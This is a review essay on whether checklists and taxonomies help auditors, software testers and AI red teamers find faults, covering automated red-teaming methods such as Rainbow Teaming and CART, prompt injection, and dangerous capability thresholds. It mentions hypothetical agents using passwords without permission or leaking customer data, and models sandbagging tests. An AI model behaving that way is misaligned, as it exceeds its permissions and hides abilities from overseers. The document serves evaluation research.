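The researchers also chose their companies partly for how well this cue worked. For eight of the ten, an earlier voice analysis had found clear signs of discomfort in the fraudulent calls and fewer in the honest ones. The experiment therefore shows that experienced auditors can use a good cue when someone points it out, but not that they would have known which cue to choose.

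### When checklists and prompts helped

Several studies found practical benefits from checklists. In the experiment by Plumlee and colleagues, auditors with a prepared checklist spent less time reviewing the evidence and finished faster than those who wrote it up. They later recognised the evidence better, and their risk ratings were no different. A team with hundreds of routine checks to complete before a release would gain a lot from such a checklist.

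Van Rinsum and colleagues review other positive results. In one study, auditors with a questionnaire about a company's controls found more weaknesses than auditors without one. In another, auditors made better probability estimates when they used a checklist designed to help them retrieve what they knew. This supports Nelson and colleagues' suggestion of listing individual errors as prompts. Working in groups may help too. *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment* (Alon and Dwyer, 2010) found that groups using a list of fraud risk factors made better decisions, even though they relied on the list less.

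Checklists tend to help people collect and remember individual facts, and the harm mostly appears when the same people turn those facts into an overall verdict. A red-flag checklist with three ticks and sixteen blanks may look reassuring, even though three serious warning signs could be enough to justify an investigation. Evaluators can separate these two jobs. Wood suggests that a junior auditor could complete the checklist and a more experienced manager could make the judgement, or that a formula could calculate the initial rating. In a study that van Rinsum and colleagues mention, a checklist did not help auditors assess the probability of fraud, but a more advanced expert system helped them distinguish fraudulent companies from honest ones.

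The quality of the items also matters. Moyes cites a survey in which audit partners considered only a third of the red flags significant predictors of fraud. A long list can therefore make it easy to miss the few items that deserve attention. The auditors in Hobson's experiment, by contrast, received a single cue that suited the material.

Some successful prompts made auditors think about how someone might be committing the fraud. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors who had to connect the red flags and unusual figures to the managers' goals identified more of the relevant fraud risks. Those who identified more relevant risks then chose more relevant procedures, the step where Asare and Wright's auditors had failed. An AI evaluator could similarly ask what a model would gain by misreporting its work and where the evidence would appear.

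A past case may encourage this kind of thinking because it shows how separate warning signs fit together. *Fraud Risk Assessment* (Bierstaker, Hanes Downey and colleagues, 2022) summarises two experiments that compared a traditional checklist with a one-page story of a real fraud, drawn from a regulator's enforcement report. The story led to better risk assessments. These are among the few direct comparisons between a checklist and a case, and they favour the case, at least for judging the risk of a kind of failure that has happened before.

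These explanations are tentative, because the experiments differ in their tasks, participants and quality of lists, and none of them varied all of these features to see which one mattered. The auditors also worked mainly from prepared files that already contained the evidence, whereas someone testing software has to make it fail before there is anything to judge.

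## Do software and AI testers find more faults when given categories?

In experiments on testing, researchers can count the faults each person finds, which is a more direct measure than an auditor's rating of fraud risk. In software, they have compared schemes for reading a document to find mistakes and for running a program to make it fail. Since 2020, a few researchers have run similar experiments with people who test language models.

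### Reading a specification for mistakes

Before programmers write software, reviewers may inspect its requirements specification, which describes what the software has to do. In a 1995 paper, Porter, Votta and Basili compared three inspection methods using 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

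The reviewers worked in teams of three. Each person read a specification alone for up to two hours, and then the team met to pool its findings. One specification described a system for monitoring water levels and had 42 known faults. The other described a car's cruise control and had 26. The researchers had not planted any of these faults.

Every reviewer received a taxonomy of eight kinds of fault, such as missing functions and inconsistent information. Some teams used only this taxonomy, which the researchers called "ad hoc" reading. Others also had a checklist that broke the taxonomy into detailed questions taken from industrial checklists. In the remaining teams, each member followed a different "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. These scenarios had little in common with those in a case library. The table shows the average share of known faults that teams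 found.

| Reviewers and document | Taxonomy only | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Students found about as many faults without the checklist as with it, and professionals found significantly more without it. However, each of the professionals' averages comes from only two inspections. Teams using scenarios found the most faults, even though the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered.

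That advantage may not be reliable. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, repeated the experiment independently with the original researchers' materials and found no evidence that scenarios worked better. They had trouble adapting the materials to reviewers with a different culture and different skills. That might explain the result, but if so, the method would be less useful to people other than its inventors.

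It is also unclear which part of the scenario method would cause any benefit, because reviewers with scenarios had a narrower subject than reviewers with the checklist and also had steps to follow. In *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, Lanubile and Calefato (2004) isolated the effect of the steps by giving all 43 graduate students a narrow focus. Some students followed active reading instructions, and others used a short checklist on the same subject. The instructions made no detectable difference to how many faults the students found or how quickly they found them, and the students preferred the checklists.

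If scenarios do help, their narrow focus is probably the reason. The hypothetical team testing a coding agent could easily try a narrow focus by giving each of its four testers ten related items from the forty-item checklist instead of the whole list.

### Writing the tests in advance

In a 2007 experiment by Itkonen and colleagues, 79 students tested a text editor that contained both real and planted faults. Each student spent one 90-minute session following test cases they had written beforehand and another exploring the program without any. They found an average of 6.37 faults with test cases and 7.04 without.

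Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, repeated the experiment with 51 students, fewer features to test and no time limit. This time the students found slightly more faults with test cases (6.06) than without (5.47). The difference was not statistically significant in either experiment.

Using test cases took much longer, however. In the second experiment, students spent an average of 14 hours writing test cases and 5 hours running them, while exploration took less than 5 hours in total. Students also submitted more false reports when they used test cases, an average of 2.90 compared with 1.84. A report counted as false if nobody could understand it, if it duplicated another report, or if it described a fault that did not exist.

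The explorers had some guidance, since their instructions listed the features to test, told them to take the viewpoint of a typical user, and suggested questions to keep in mind. The experiment therefore compares a few broad headings with detailed tests that people wrote for themselves. It suggests that writing the extra detail took a great deal of work and helped testers find few additional faults. Detailed tests have other uses. Itkonen and Mäntylä accept that they help large organisations manage and control testing, and an AI developer has to run the same tests on two versions of a model to compare them.

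Longer sessions may also favour prepared tests. In the second experiment, students who spent longer running their test cases tended to find more faults (a correlation of 0.45), but students who spent longer exploring did not (0.03). Explorers may have run out of new ideas, or the slower explorers may have been less skilled, and the correlations can't show which explanation is right.

### A list of capabilities for testing language models

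Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted ideas from software testing to language models. Despite its name, their CheckList method is a taxonomy. It is a grid with ten suggested capabilities as its rows, including vocabulary, negation, fairness and the order of events. The three columns are types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. For instance, a model that rates the sentiment of a text should recognise "I didn't love the food" as negative.
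- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its rating more positive.

A tester goes through the grid and tries to write tests for each combination that makes sense. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 76.4% of the examples in one simple negation test, 20.8% in a test that changed a location and 34.6% in a test that added a negative phrase.

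The researchers then gave 18 people two hours to test a model. Some had no help, some received the list of capabilities, and some received both the list and templates, which are sentences with blanks that software fills in to produce many examples.

| Help provided | Capabilities tested | Serious bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 7.8 | 6.2 |

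The list raised the average by 3.3 serious bugs, and the templates added another 0.7. The list led people to test capabilities they would otherwise have left out, which fits the fault tree experiments, where people gave too little weight to causes that nobody had named for them. It apparently did not make anyone better at testing a particular capability, since people in all three groups found between 0.7 and 0.8 serious bugs for each capability they tested.

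The experiment had only 18 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain. The models of that period also had bugs in almost every area. For example, three commercial sentiment models failed at least 90% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". When serious bugs are that widespread, people who test more areas are almost certain to find more of them. Current models handle such sentences easily, and their serious failures are rarer and harder to trigger. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how testers search than about how many faults a list would reveal in a current model.

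The bug counts also don't show whether people with the list became less likely to look beyond it, as Seow's participants did when they used a restrictive audit aid. Ribeiro and colleagues describe their list as a starting point and tell users to add capabilities of their own.

The method also helped people who knew their model well. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment model found many new bugs with CheckList, even though it had already tested the model extensively and customers were using it. The study had no comparison group for this team, so any extra testing session might have turned up some of those bugs.

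### Why testers stay near the faults they know

Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, suggest why unaided testers explore so little of a model's behaviour. They compare testing to hill-climbing, a search method that always moves to the best nearby point and so can get stuck on a small hill and never reach a higher one. A tester who finds a failure tries similar inputs and finds more failures. Each one seems like progress, so the tester keeps going in the same area and may never examine the rest of the model's behaviour.

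For example, someone testing a filter for toxic comments might try racist remarks and then rephrase them. If that person has never worked on misinformation, they may not think to test whether the filter catches false stories that spread hatred.

The researchers built a tool called WEAVER to widen the search. During testing, the user types in a topic, and a language model in effect drafts a taxonomy by listing related concepts. It uses 25 kinds of relation, such as types of the thing, places where it occurs and motives behind it. The tool first recommends ten concepts that differ from one another in meaning but are likely to come up in connection with the topic. The user can expand any of them, ask for more or add new ones.

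Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT judged a text's position on feminism or climate change. Each student spent 30 minutes on one topic with WEAVER and 30 minutes on the other without it. In each session, they tested for 25 minutes, then spent 5 minutes choosing concepts worth testing in future. Software suggested individual test cases in both conditions, so only the help with concepts differed.

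Students identified 57.6% more concepts with the WEAVER tool. As they worked without it, their new concepts more often resembled ones they had already chosen. But they found about 11 failing cases with or without the tool.

This result does not contradict the CheckList experiment, because the two studies counted different things. In CheckList, one test contains many examples of the same behaviour, so a tester cannot raise the bug total by rewording a single example. Yang and colleagues counted failing cases, so eleven variations on one weakness added as much to the total as eleven separate weaknesses. Hill-climbing collects failing cases quickly, and participants had only 25 minutes. The researchers expect that in a longer session people without WEAVER would run out of concepts and fall behind. The correlations in Itkonen and Mäntylä's second experiment are compatible with this, but neither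 study tested it directly.

Across four testing tasks, the concepts generated by WEAVER's language model covered 91% of those that researchers had gathered from people and documents. For two of the tasks, the comparison list was everything the 20 students had thought of without WEAVER, so one tester with the tool had access to most of the ideas of a fairly large group. This measure can't detect a failure that neither the students nor the language model thought of.

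Some of the concepts the tool missed were combinations of two others. For example, it might list fossil fuels and developing countries, but not the use of fossil fuels in developing countries. That could be a serious gap in a safety evaluation. The invented coding agent might handle passwords properly and work well under a deadline, yet use a password without permission when short of time. Separate headings for passwords and deadlines would not prompt anyone to test the two together.

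### Writing a test compared with answering a question

Financial auditors with checklists often became less alert to fraud, whereas CheckList's users found more than twice as many serious bugs. This may be because an auditor can answer a red flag about a dominant chief executive with yes or no and move on, while a tester given the word "negation" has to think of sentences that might confuse the model.

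Fogelström and Gorschek, in *Test-case Driven versus Checklist-based Inspections of Software Requirements*, came close to testing this idea. Their 21 master's students inspected one specification with a nine-question checklist and another by writing test cases for its requirements. Two groups of students used the methods in opposite orders. The first group found 39% of the major faults when writing test cases and 27% with the checklist. The second found 31% when writing test cases and 20% with the checklist.

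With the checklist, students reported more problems overall, but over 60% of these were false alarms. When they wrote test cases, 51% of reported problems were false alarms in one group and 42% in the other. Someone who tries to write a test for a requirement may notice that a supposed problem isn't one, or that a missing detail makes the test impossible to write.

The experiment has a significant weakness, though, because everyone used the checklist on the specification for an online shop and wrote test cases for the one for a cash machine. The researchers tried to make the documents equally difficult, but some of the difference in results could still come from the documents.

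Other results do not fit the explanation well. Lanubile and Calefato found no benefit from active instructions when both groups had an equally narrow focus. In Itkonen and Mäntylä's experiment, students who wrote tests in advance found no more faults than those who did exploratory testing, and submitted more false reports. Porter and Votta's professionals did better with a bare taxonomy than with a checklist, although neither group had to write tests.

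The two lines of research also differ in what participants had to produce. In most of the fraud experiments, auditors gave an overall rating, and checklists did most of their harm to those ratings. Testers looked for bugs, and their count can only go up, because a passed test does not cancel a failed one. If this explains the contrast, a taxonomy could help a team find more failures and still make its final report too reassuring. The testing experiments can't confirm this, because none of them asked participants how safe the whole system was.

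Even this explanation does not account for Porter and Votta's results, since their reviewers only had to find faults and the checklist still did not help. But those reviewers already had the eight categories, so the checklist's questions may have told them little new. CheckList's users, by contrast, learned of capabilities they would probably have skipped. Together, the experiments suggest that categories help most when they point testers to areas they would otherwise miss, and that turning the same categories into detailed questions adds much less. Writing tests may also help, but the evidence for that is weaker.

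### When an AI model suggests the tests and the verdicts

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which AI models helped people think of tests and judge the results. They asked 71 students, most of whom had never done red teaming, to make a shopping assistant fail. The assistant ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 model. Each student worked for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 without.

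All the students had seen a taxonomy of eight types of failure, including privacy violations, made-up product details and unjustified confidence. In the assisted condition, one AI model proposed attacks and labelled each with a strategy, such as pretending to have professional credentials or building a false claim into a question. A second model, the Detector, read the finished conversation and flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report.

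The students' average attack success rate rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. Although 30 students improved, 6 did worse and 35 had no successful attacks in either condition. Those who benefited often said the suggestions gave them somewhere to start.

With AI suggestions, the average number of strategies each student tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3. The average number of failure types they covered rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, which could be due to chance. All the students had already seen the failure types, but only the AI suggestions showed them the strategies, so this may be another case of categories helping when they are new to the tester. But the students also made more attacks with the suggestions (310) than without (248). Strategies per attack barely changed, from about 0.72 to 0.76, so much of the extra variety may have come from the extra attacks.

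The suggestions also helped individual students more than the class as a whole. Without any help, the 71 students had together tried every strategy and found every failure type. A large group of testers may therefore need a detailed taxonomy less than one person working alone does. But a large group can still leave some strategies barely tested. Only two unassisted students tried false credentials, and only two asked directly for private information.

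Suggestions could also narrow the search. Six students said the AI model's examples had shaped or limited their own ideas, and one began writing attacks in the same style after using a few of them. This looks like the hill-climbing that Yang and colleagues describe, except that the search starts from one of the model's examples.

Help with judging the results was more troubling. The Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attacks. Only 51 of the 310 produced the failure the student was aiming for, so at least 224 of the flags came from attacks that missed their aim. Some of these flags may have marked real failures of another type, but students complained that the Detector flagged harmless conversations. Even so, they entered the same failure category as the Detector for 96% of the flagged attacks, and they submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged.

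Students rated 43% of the assisted attacks as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of the unassisted ones. The students became more worried with assistance, whereas the fraud checklists usually made auditors less worried. A ready-made structure seems to have influenced the verdict in both settings, and the students behaved most like auditors who left last year's answers on a prefilled form. However, the assisted students used all three AI helpers at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the Detector. The students may also have agreed with some flags because those flags were correct.

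Park and colleagues later showed the records to four people who evaluate AI systems for online shops. They wanted to know how thoroughly testers had covered each area, whether an attack would work again after a fix, and whether the AI helpers were reliable. Testers could partly answer the last question by recording their own verdicts before seeing the AI model's, which is also the remedy for prefilled forms.

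## What does a taxonomy of harms do to red teaming?

Many red-teaming exercises start from a taxonomy of harms, with categories such as hate speech, dangerous medical advice and help with crime. Someone then has to devise a conversation that might lead a model to produce, for example, hate speech. As the shopping-assistant experiment suggested, testers who know the types of failure may still need ways to attack, so several methods combine a list of harms with a list of ways to elicit them.

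### Turning a category into an attack

Organisers who work with human testers can write instructions with parameters, which are slots that they fill differently for each tester. At Google, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, gave each red teamer up to five:

- a rule from the company's content policy that the model should be made to break
- how hard to push (low, medium or high)
- a kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information or entertainment
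- a topic, which the tester chose before starting
- for rules about hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both.

One tester might be asked to draw out stereotypes about Black women, pushing moderately hard, while using the model for entertainment, and the next would get a different combination. Testers still wrote the conversations themselves, which averaged about 16 turns.

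Software can also write the attacks. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues introduced a method called HARM. They divided eight broad categories of harm into 71 areas and then into 2,255 short descriptors, most of them with help from GPT-4. They combined these with six styles of questioning, including role play, false premises and moral dilemmas. A language model then wrote about 128,000 questions, and the software was more likely to pick descriptors that had few questions so far.

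This covers the descriptors evenly but not the harms. The bias category came from an existing list of nearly 600 descriptors, so it would get about a quarter of the questions, twice what it would get if they were split equally among the eight categories.

### Searching a grid cell by cell

Automated methods can arrange harms and attack styles in a grid and search it systematically. An early example is the work of Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*. Their grid has ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack, and each of its 100 cells stores the best attack found so far. A round of the search goes as follows:

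1. The software picks a stored attack at random and chooses a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current attack is weak.
2. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell, changing first the harm and then the style. For instance, it turned a role-played question about sneaking into a secure building into a misspelled question about scamming a rich person.
3. The software throws the new attack away if its wording is too close to the original.
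4. The target, which is the model under test, responds to the new attack.
5. A judge model compares this response with the target's response to the attack already in the cell. The attack that drew out the more harmful response keeps the place.

The software chooses the cell before the attack is written because a language model that chose the cells could miss whole categories. Moving attacks between cells also helps. The method outperformed one version that wrote every attack from scratch and another that only reworked attacks within their own cells.

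After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored attacks worked against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Each cell stores one attack, so about 92 of the 100 combinations had at least one attack that worked. The 92% figure doesn't measure how often the models would fail in normal use or how many separate weaknesses fall within one cell.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method from Microsoft Research that uses a different grid, crossing 12 risks with nine capabilities. The risks include "permission creep", in which an agent takes more access than its task requires. The capabilities include reasoning, using tools and working across languages. A tester can examine prompt injection as a failure to follow the right instructions, as a misuse of tools, or as a weakness in a particular language. The researchers use the grid to make sure that early tests cover every risk, to find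 combinations with few or no tests, and to see whether a model's failures are limited to one capability.

A CART round has seven steps. The software reads the results so far, chooses a risk and an attack strategy, and looks for a related case in a library of 4,090 cases. A model called the Challenger writes a test, the target responds, and a judge model assesses the response. The software then scores and saves the result, which influences the next round.

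Once the software has tried every risk, it chooses among them mainly by Thompson sampling, a method for dividing effort between promising options and uncertain ones. For each risk it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(failures + 1, passes + 1)

and then tests the risk with the highest number. The distribution represents the failure rates that are plausible given the results so far. Suppose one risk has produced six failures in ten tests. A risk that has passed its only test would still draw a higher number about one time in five, because a single test is weak evidence. A risk that has passed ten tests would do so only about once in 500 times. If those ten tests happened to be poor ones, the search might hardly return to that risk.

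Rainbow Teaming therefore concentrates on cells where its attacks are still weak, while CART concentrates on risks that have already produced failures. In CART's tests of agents, one weakness, the registration of malicious tools, accounted for the largest share of both tests and failures. Concentrating tests in this way is useful for learning how far a known weakness extends, but a reader who saw only the list of failures could easily assume that the model is most vulnerable where the search tested most.

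CART found more failures than replaying stored cases did, for every model where the researchers could compare the two. The grid may not be the reason, because CART also rewrote the cases and learned from earlier results. But the grid did reveal that stored cases from three standard benchmarks exercised only three of the nine capabilities for six of the seven models. CART's coverage was also incomplete, since it recorded no tests of self-correction for Claude Opus 4.8.

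Even with the same grid and the same target, results depended heavily on which model wrote the tests. Zhang and colleagues tried all 49 combinations of seven models as Challenger and judge, with Kimi K2.6 as the target. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77%. The choice of Challenger accounted for about 74% of the variation and the choice of judge for about 6%. Two teams could therefore test a model against the same taxonomy and reach very different conclusions about it.

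### What STAR tested and what it left out

STAR provides some of the best evidence on how parameterised instructions steer human testers. In January 2024, 227 red teamers produced 8,360 dialogues. Weidinger and colleagues compared a sample of these with dialogues from two efforts that gave people more freedom. In the first, published in 2022, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to make a model behave badly. The second was a three-day public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. They also included conversations that real users had flagged because a model did something they didn't want.

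Software grouped all these dialogues by meaning into 20 clusters, which reviewers then named. The table shows the number of dialogues in seven of the clusters.

| Cluster | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 1,013 | 140 | 45 | 65 |
| Racism | 645 | 75 | 80 | 54 |
| Medical and wellness | 564 | 139 | 147 | 124 |
| Help with malicious acts | 39 | 797 | 35 | 13 |
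| Refusals and AI training | 35 | 128 | 682 | 347 |
| Advice and recommendations | 52 | 20 | 16 | 954 |
| Image analysis and software | 0 | 1 | 11 | 426 |
| All 20 clusters | 3,976 | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,165 |

STAR's testers mostly tested the subjects their instructions specified. Bias, racism and medicine made up 56% of the STAR sample, and the researchers chose to focus on hate speech and stereotypes. Low counts for other subjects therefore reflect that choice rather than a flaw in the method, which other teams could apply to any subject.

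Dialogues from the freer efforts also clustered, but on subjects that nobody had singled out. Anthropic's crowdworkers often asked for help with malicious acts or for sexually explicit stories, while DEF CON contestants often went after passwords and personal data. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage than detailed ones. The counts only partly support this. The three largest clusters held 52% of Anthropic's dialogues and 43% of DEF CON's, so STAR was about as concentrated as Anthropic's effort and more concentrated than DEF CON's. The parameters did clearly give STAR's organisers control over what testers focused on.

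The table's last two clusters, which cover advice, recommendations, image analysis and software, accounted for 44% of real users' flagged conversations but only 1% of STAR's. Removing the taxonomy would probably not have closed this gap, because the share was also about 1% in each of the two freer efforts, and STAR had more dialogues about advice than either of them.

Some of the gap may not concern safety, since a user might flag a model for dull advice or code that doesn't run. STAR's testers also couldn't upload files, which ruled out many image tasks regardless of their instructions. The comparison is further limited because the four collections involved different people and models, and the researchers did not compare how many serious failures each approach found.

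Even so, some of those flagged conversations probably involved real harm, such as bad advice that a user trusted. A red teamer who sets out to make a model break a rule may never ask an ordinary question and check whether the answer is safe. Microsoft's red team reports in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that testers tend to overlook failures that happen to well-meaning users. The team recommends first identifying the effects a product could have in the world, then choosing attacks that might cause them.

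### How the wording of instructions affects results

Organisers also have to decide how narrowly to describe a harm. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises run by AI companies and at DEF CON. They describe a trade-off between specific instructions, which steer testers towards problems the organisers already had in mind, and vague ones, which may produce findings with little relevance to real use.

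Vague instructions didn't reliably produce variety either. Crowdworkers and contestants, who had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, often returned to areas where attacks were easy, much as unaided testers stay near the faults they know. Harder areas may have gone untested. Experts who had months explored different risks in more depth, so some of the narrowness blamed on instructions may come from a lack of time.

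Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, varied the instructions while keeping everything else the same, which none of those exercises did. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest named instructions for making the poison ricin. An AI model acting as the attacker wrote 100 attacks for each set and tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total.

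The broadest and narrowest descriptions both led to more successful attacks than the middle one, "loss of life". One guess is that a broad description lets the attacker choose whatever is easiest and a narrow one provides a concrete goal, while "loss of life" does neither very well. The same pattern appeared when the researchers used a frontier model as both attacker and target.

Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on level of detail, which the researchers varied themselves. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which also differed in many other ways. A higher success rate also doesn't mean better coverage.

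Feffer and colleagues conclude that the designers of a red-teaming exercise largely decide which risks it covers, so reports should disclose the instructions given to red teamers. Their review of 228 exercises and methods found that many reports do not. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that the instructions and the make-up of the team can strongly influence which risks red teamers examine, and that red teaming can miss important classes of risk.

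### When developers prepare for the categories

A published taxonomy also gives developers time to prepare. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. They argue that defenders who see a taxonomy in advance often strengthen the system against the failures it names, which makes attacks based on it less useful. Red teamers then face pressure to invent something new. A taxonomy that should have been a flexible guide can also become a rigid script.

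This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Most of that evidence comes from one participant, whose manager told the team to use its imagination because engineers would already have blocked any strategy documented online. The manager was talking about known attack methods, not categories of harm. A developer could block a well-known jailbreak and leave the model just as willing to give dangerous medical advice when someone asks in another way.

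Red teaming is partly meant to prepare developers for known categories of harm, and fixing a named weakness makes the model safer. But the test results become misleading when people treat them as a measure of safety in general. Suppose the developer of a coding agent knows that testers will look for leaked secrets, and trains the agent never to print a password. The agent may then pass every test in that category while still copying customers' addresses into a public file. A different problem arises when a manager assumes that engineers have already fixed the weaknesses that known attacks exploit, because nobody then checks whether the fixes work.

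Other interviews give more direct evidence that a fixed scheme can narrow the work. One participant was on a team of four that checked comments an AI system wrote on a social media platform. The members divided a list of keywords among themselves, and even their discussions stayed within those keywords. Another participant received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. These lists work more like checklists than taxonomies, since each item names a specific word to look for. They don't cover harmful answers that avoid those words.

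The participants' employers may have contributed as much to this narrowness as the lists did. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry, because that was enough to escape the regulators' attention. A better taxonomy would not help much at a company with that goal. The sample was also small, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, so the interviews show that these problems occur but not how common they are.

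### What categories make possible

Categories let evaluators compare models on each type of harm, which a collection of successful attacks does not. In the HARM experiments, Zhang and colleagues scored six open models from 0 to 100 for safety, using the same questions for each. Vicuna and Zephyr had similar overall scores of 78 and 76, but Vicuna scored 82 on crime to Zephyr's 66, and Zephyr scored 84 on misinformation to Vicuna's 75. A developer choosing between them for a news service would need the separate scores. These models are now old, but the same comparison would work for newer ones.

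A taxonomy can also direct attention to people whom attackers would otherwise neglect. STAR's instructions spread attacks fairly evenly across combinations of race and gender. The model's rate of hate speech and stereotypes did not differ significantly by race alone or by gender alone, but it did for some combinations. Exploratory tests suggested that the model treated some groups of non-white women worse. A team that tested race and gender separately could easily have missed this.

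Weidinger and colleagues had members of the targeted group assess many of the dialogues. These judges said the model had broken the hate speech rule in about 50% of cases, compared with 41% for judges outside the group. The two sets of judges did not differ clearly on stereotypes. Attackers from inside and outside the group were about equally successful, so matching people to categories seems to have helped more with recognising harm than with eliciting it.

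Covering harms evenly requires enough suitable people as well as enough categories. STAR's organisers couldn't recruit their target number of non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men, so those parts of the plan received fewer attacks. The written taxonomy at least made the shortfall visible, because the organisers had a target to compare the numbers with, which they would not have had in an open-ended exercise.

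Despite their criticism, Ren and colleagues also recommend taxonomies to help red teamers compare and combine strategies and find blind spots.

### Who gets to write the categories

Developers usually write the taxonomy, and they can leave out harms that users would have named. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) criticize in-house red teaming for this in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. They add that popular taxonomies are often too general to guide tests in a particular country or setting. They propose involving the public and describe three exercises from late 2024.

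In a pilot red-teaming exercise run with the US standards agency NIST, 457 people attacked three systems. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. The participants were varied, but they all looked for failures the organisers had chosen. Opening an exercise to the public brings in new ways of causing failures and new opinions about what is harmful, but it adds no new categories unless participants can propose them.

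A follow-up exercise came closer to providing one. The organisers drew testers from the 30 highest scorers in the pilot and asked them to attack office software using six categories from a NIST taxonomy, and to assess how useful the taxonomy was for each task. The third exercise, organised with Singapore's media regulator, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and their languages, where an English-speaking team might not recognise an insult or stereotype.

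Microsoft's team also treats its categories as provisional. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* points out that red teamers, unlike benchmarks, can come across new harms and help define them. The team uses its own taxonomy to organise findings, but acknowledges that any single framework is often too restrictive. Provisional categories only work if testers are allowed to report a failure that fits none of them, and if someone then revises the taxonomy.

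## What do dangerous capability evaluations miss when they test against fixed thresholds?

In a frontier safety framework, an AI company publicly lists the catastrophic dangers it will watch for and commits to a response if a model becomes capable of causing one. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether new models could cause any of them.

### From a threat to a test

The company starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause a particular harm and how. It then sets a capability threshold for that harm, and evaluators design tests to show whether a model has reached it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' policies, describes what should ideally follow. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching level. If the company can't strengthen its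 safeguards enough, it pauses development or deployment.

For example, one outcome Meta's framework aims to prevent is an automated break-in at a company-sized network that follows good security practice, with up-to-date software and logins that need more than a password. In the matching threat scenario, an AI system carries out every stage of the attack by itself, for instance to hold the company to ransom. Meta then lists abilities that would make the scenario possible.

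An evaluator could test for this threshold with a cyber range, a simulated network in which an AI agent has to reach a protected piece of data. If the agent reaches the data without help on a range with the right defences, it has probably met the threshold. If it doesn't, the evaluator records the result and moves on to the next danger, such as biological weapons. This procedure is much like a checklist, although each item requires a lot of expert judgement.

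Each step leaves something out. That scenario doesn't cover an AI system that robs thousands of badly defended small businesses, which would need its own item. A range with no simulated employees can't show whether the agent would trick an employee into handing over a password. A score for reaching the data doesn't record what else the agent did on the way.

### What a fixed threshold is good for

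A threshold ties a test result to an action, such as the tighter security that OpenAI adopted for GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators can also repeat the same tests on each new model to see how quickly models are approaching the threshold.

Written thresholds also help outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a company that never states how much risk it will accept still sets a limit through the safeguards it chooses. Outsiders can't easily examine that limit, whereas a written one also lets them notice when the company loosens it. Elon Musk's company xAI put specific capability thresholds in its draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. Without the numbers in the draft, outsiders could not have noticed the change or seen that xAI's Grok 4 model, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

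California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

These benefits depend on precise wording, which most frameworks lack. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and most wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. A vague threshold still steers evaluators towards the named dangers, which is a checklist's main weakness, but it doesn't give them the clear answer that makes a checklist useful.

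### How far companies promise to look for other dangers

Most of the twelve companies monitor two to four areas, usually cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. A company can include some forms of misalignment in these areas if it thinks to name them. OpenAI, for instance, separately tracks sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests.

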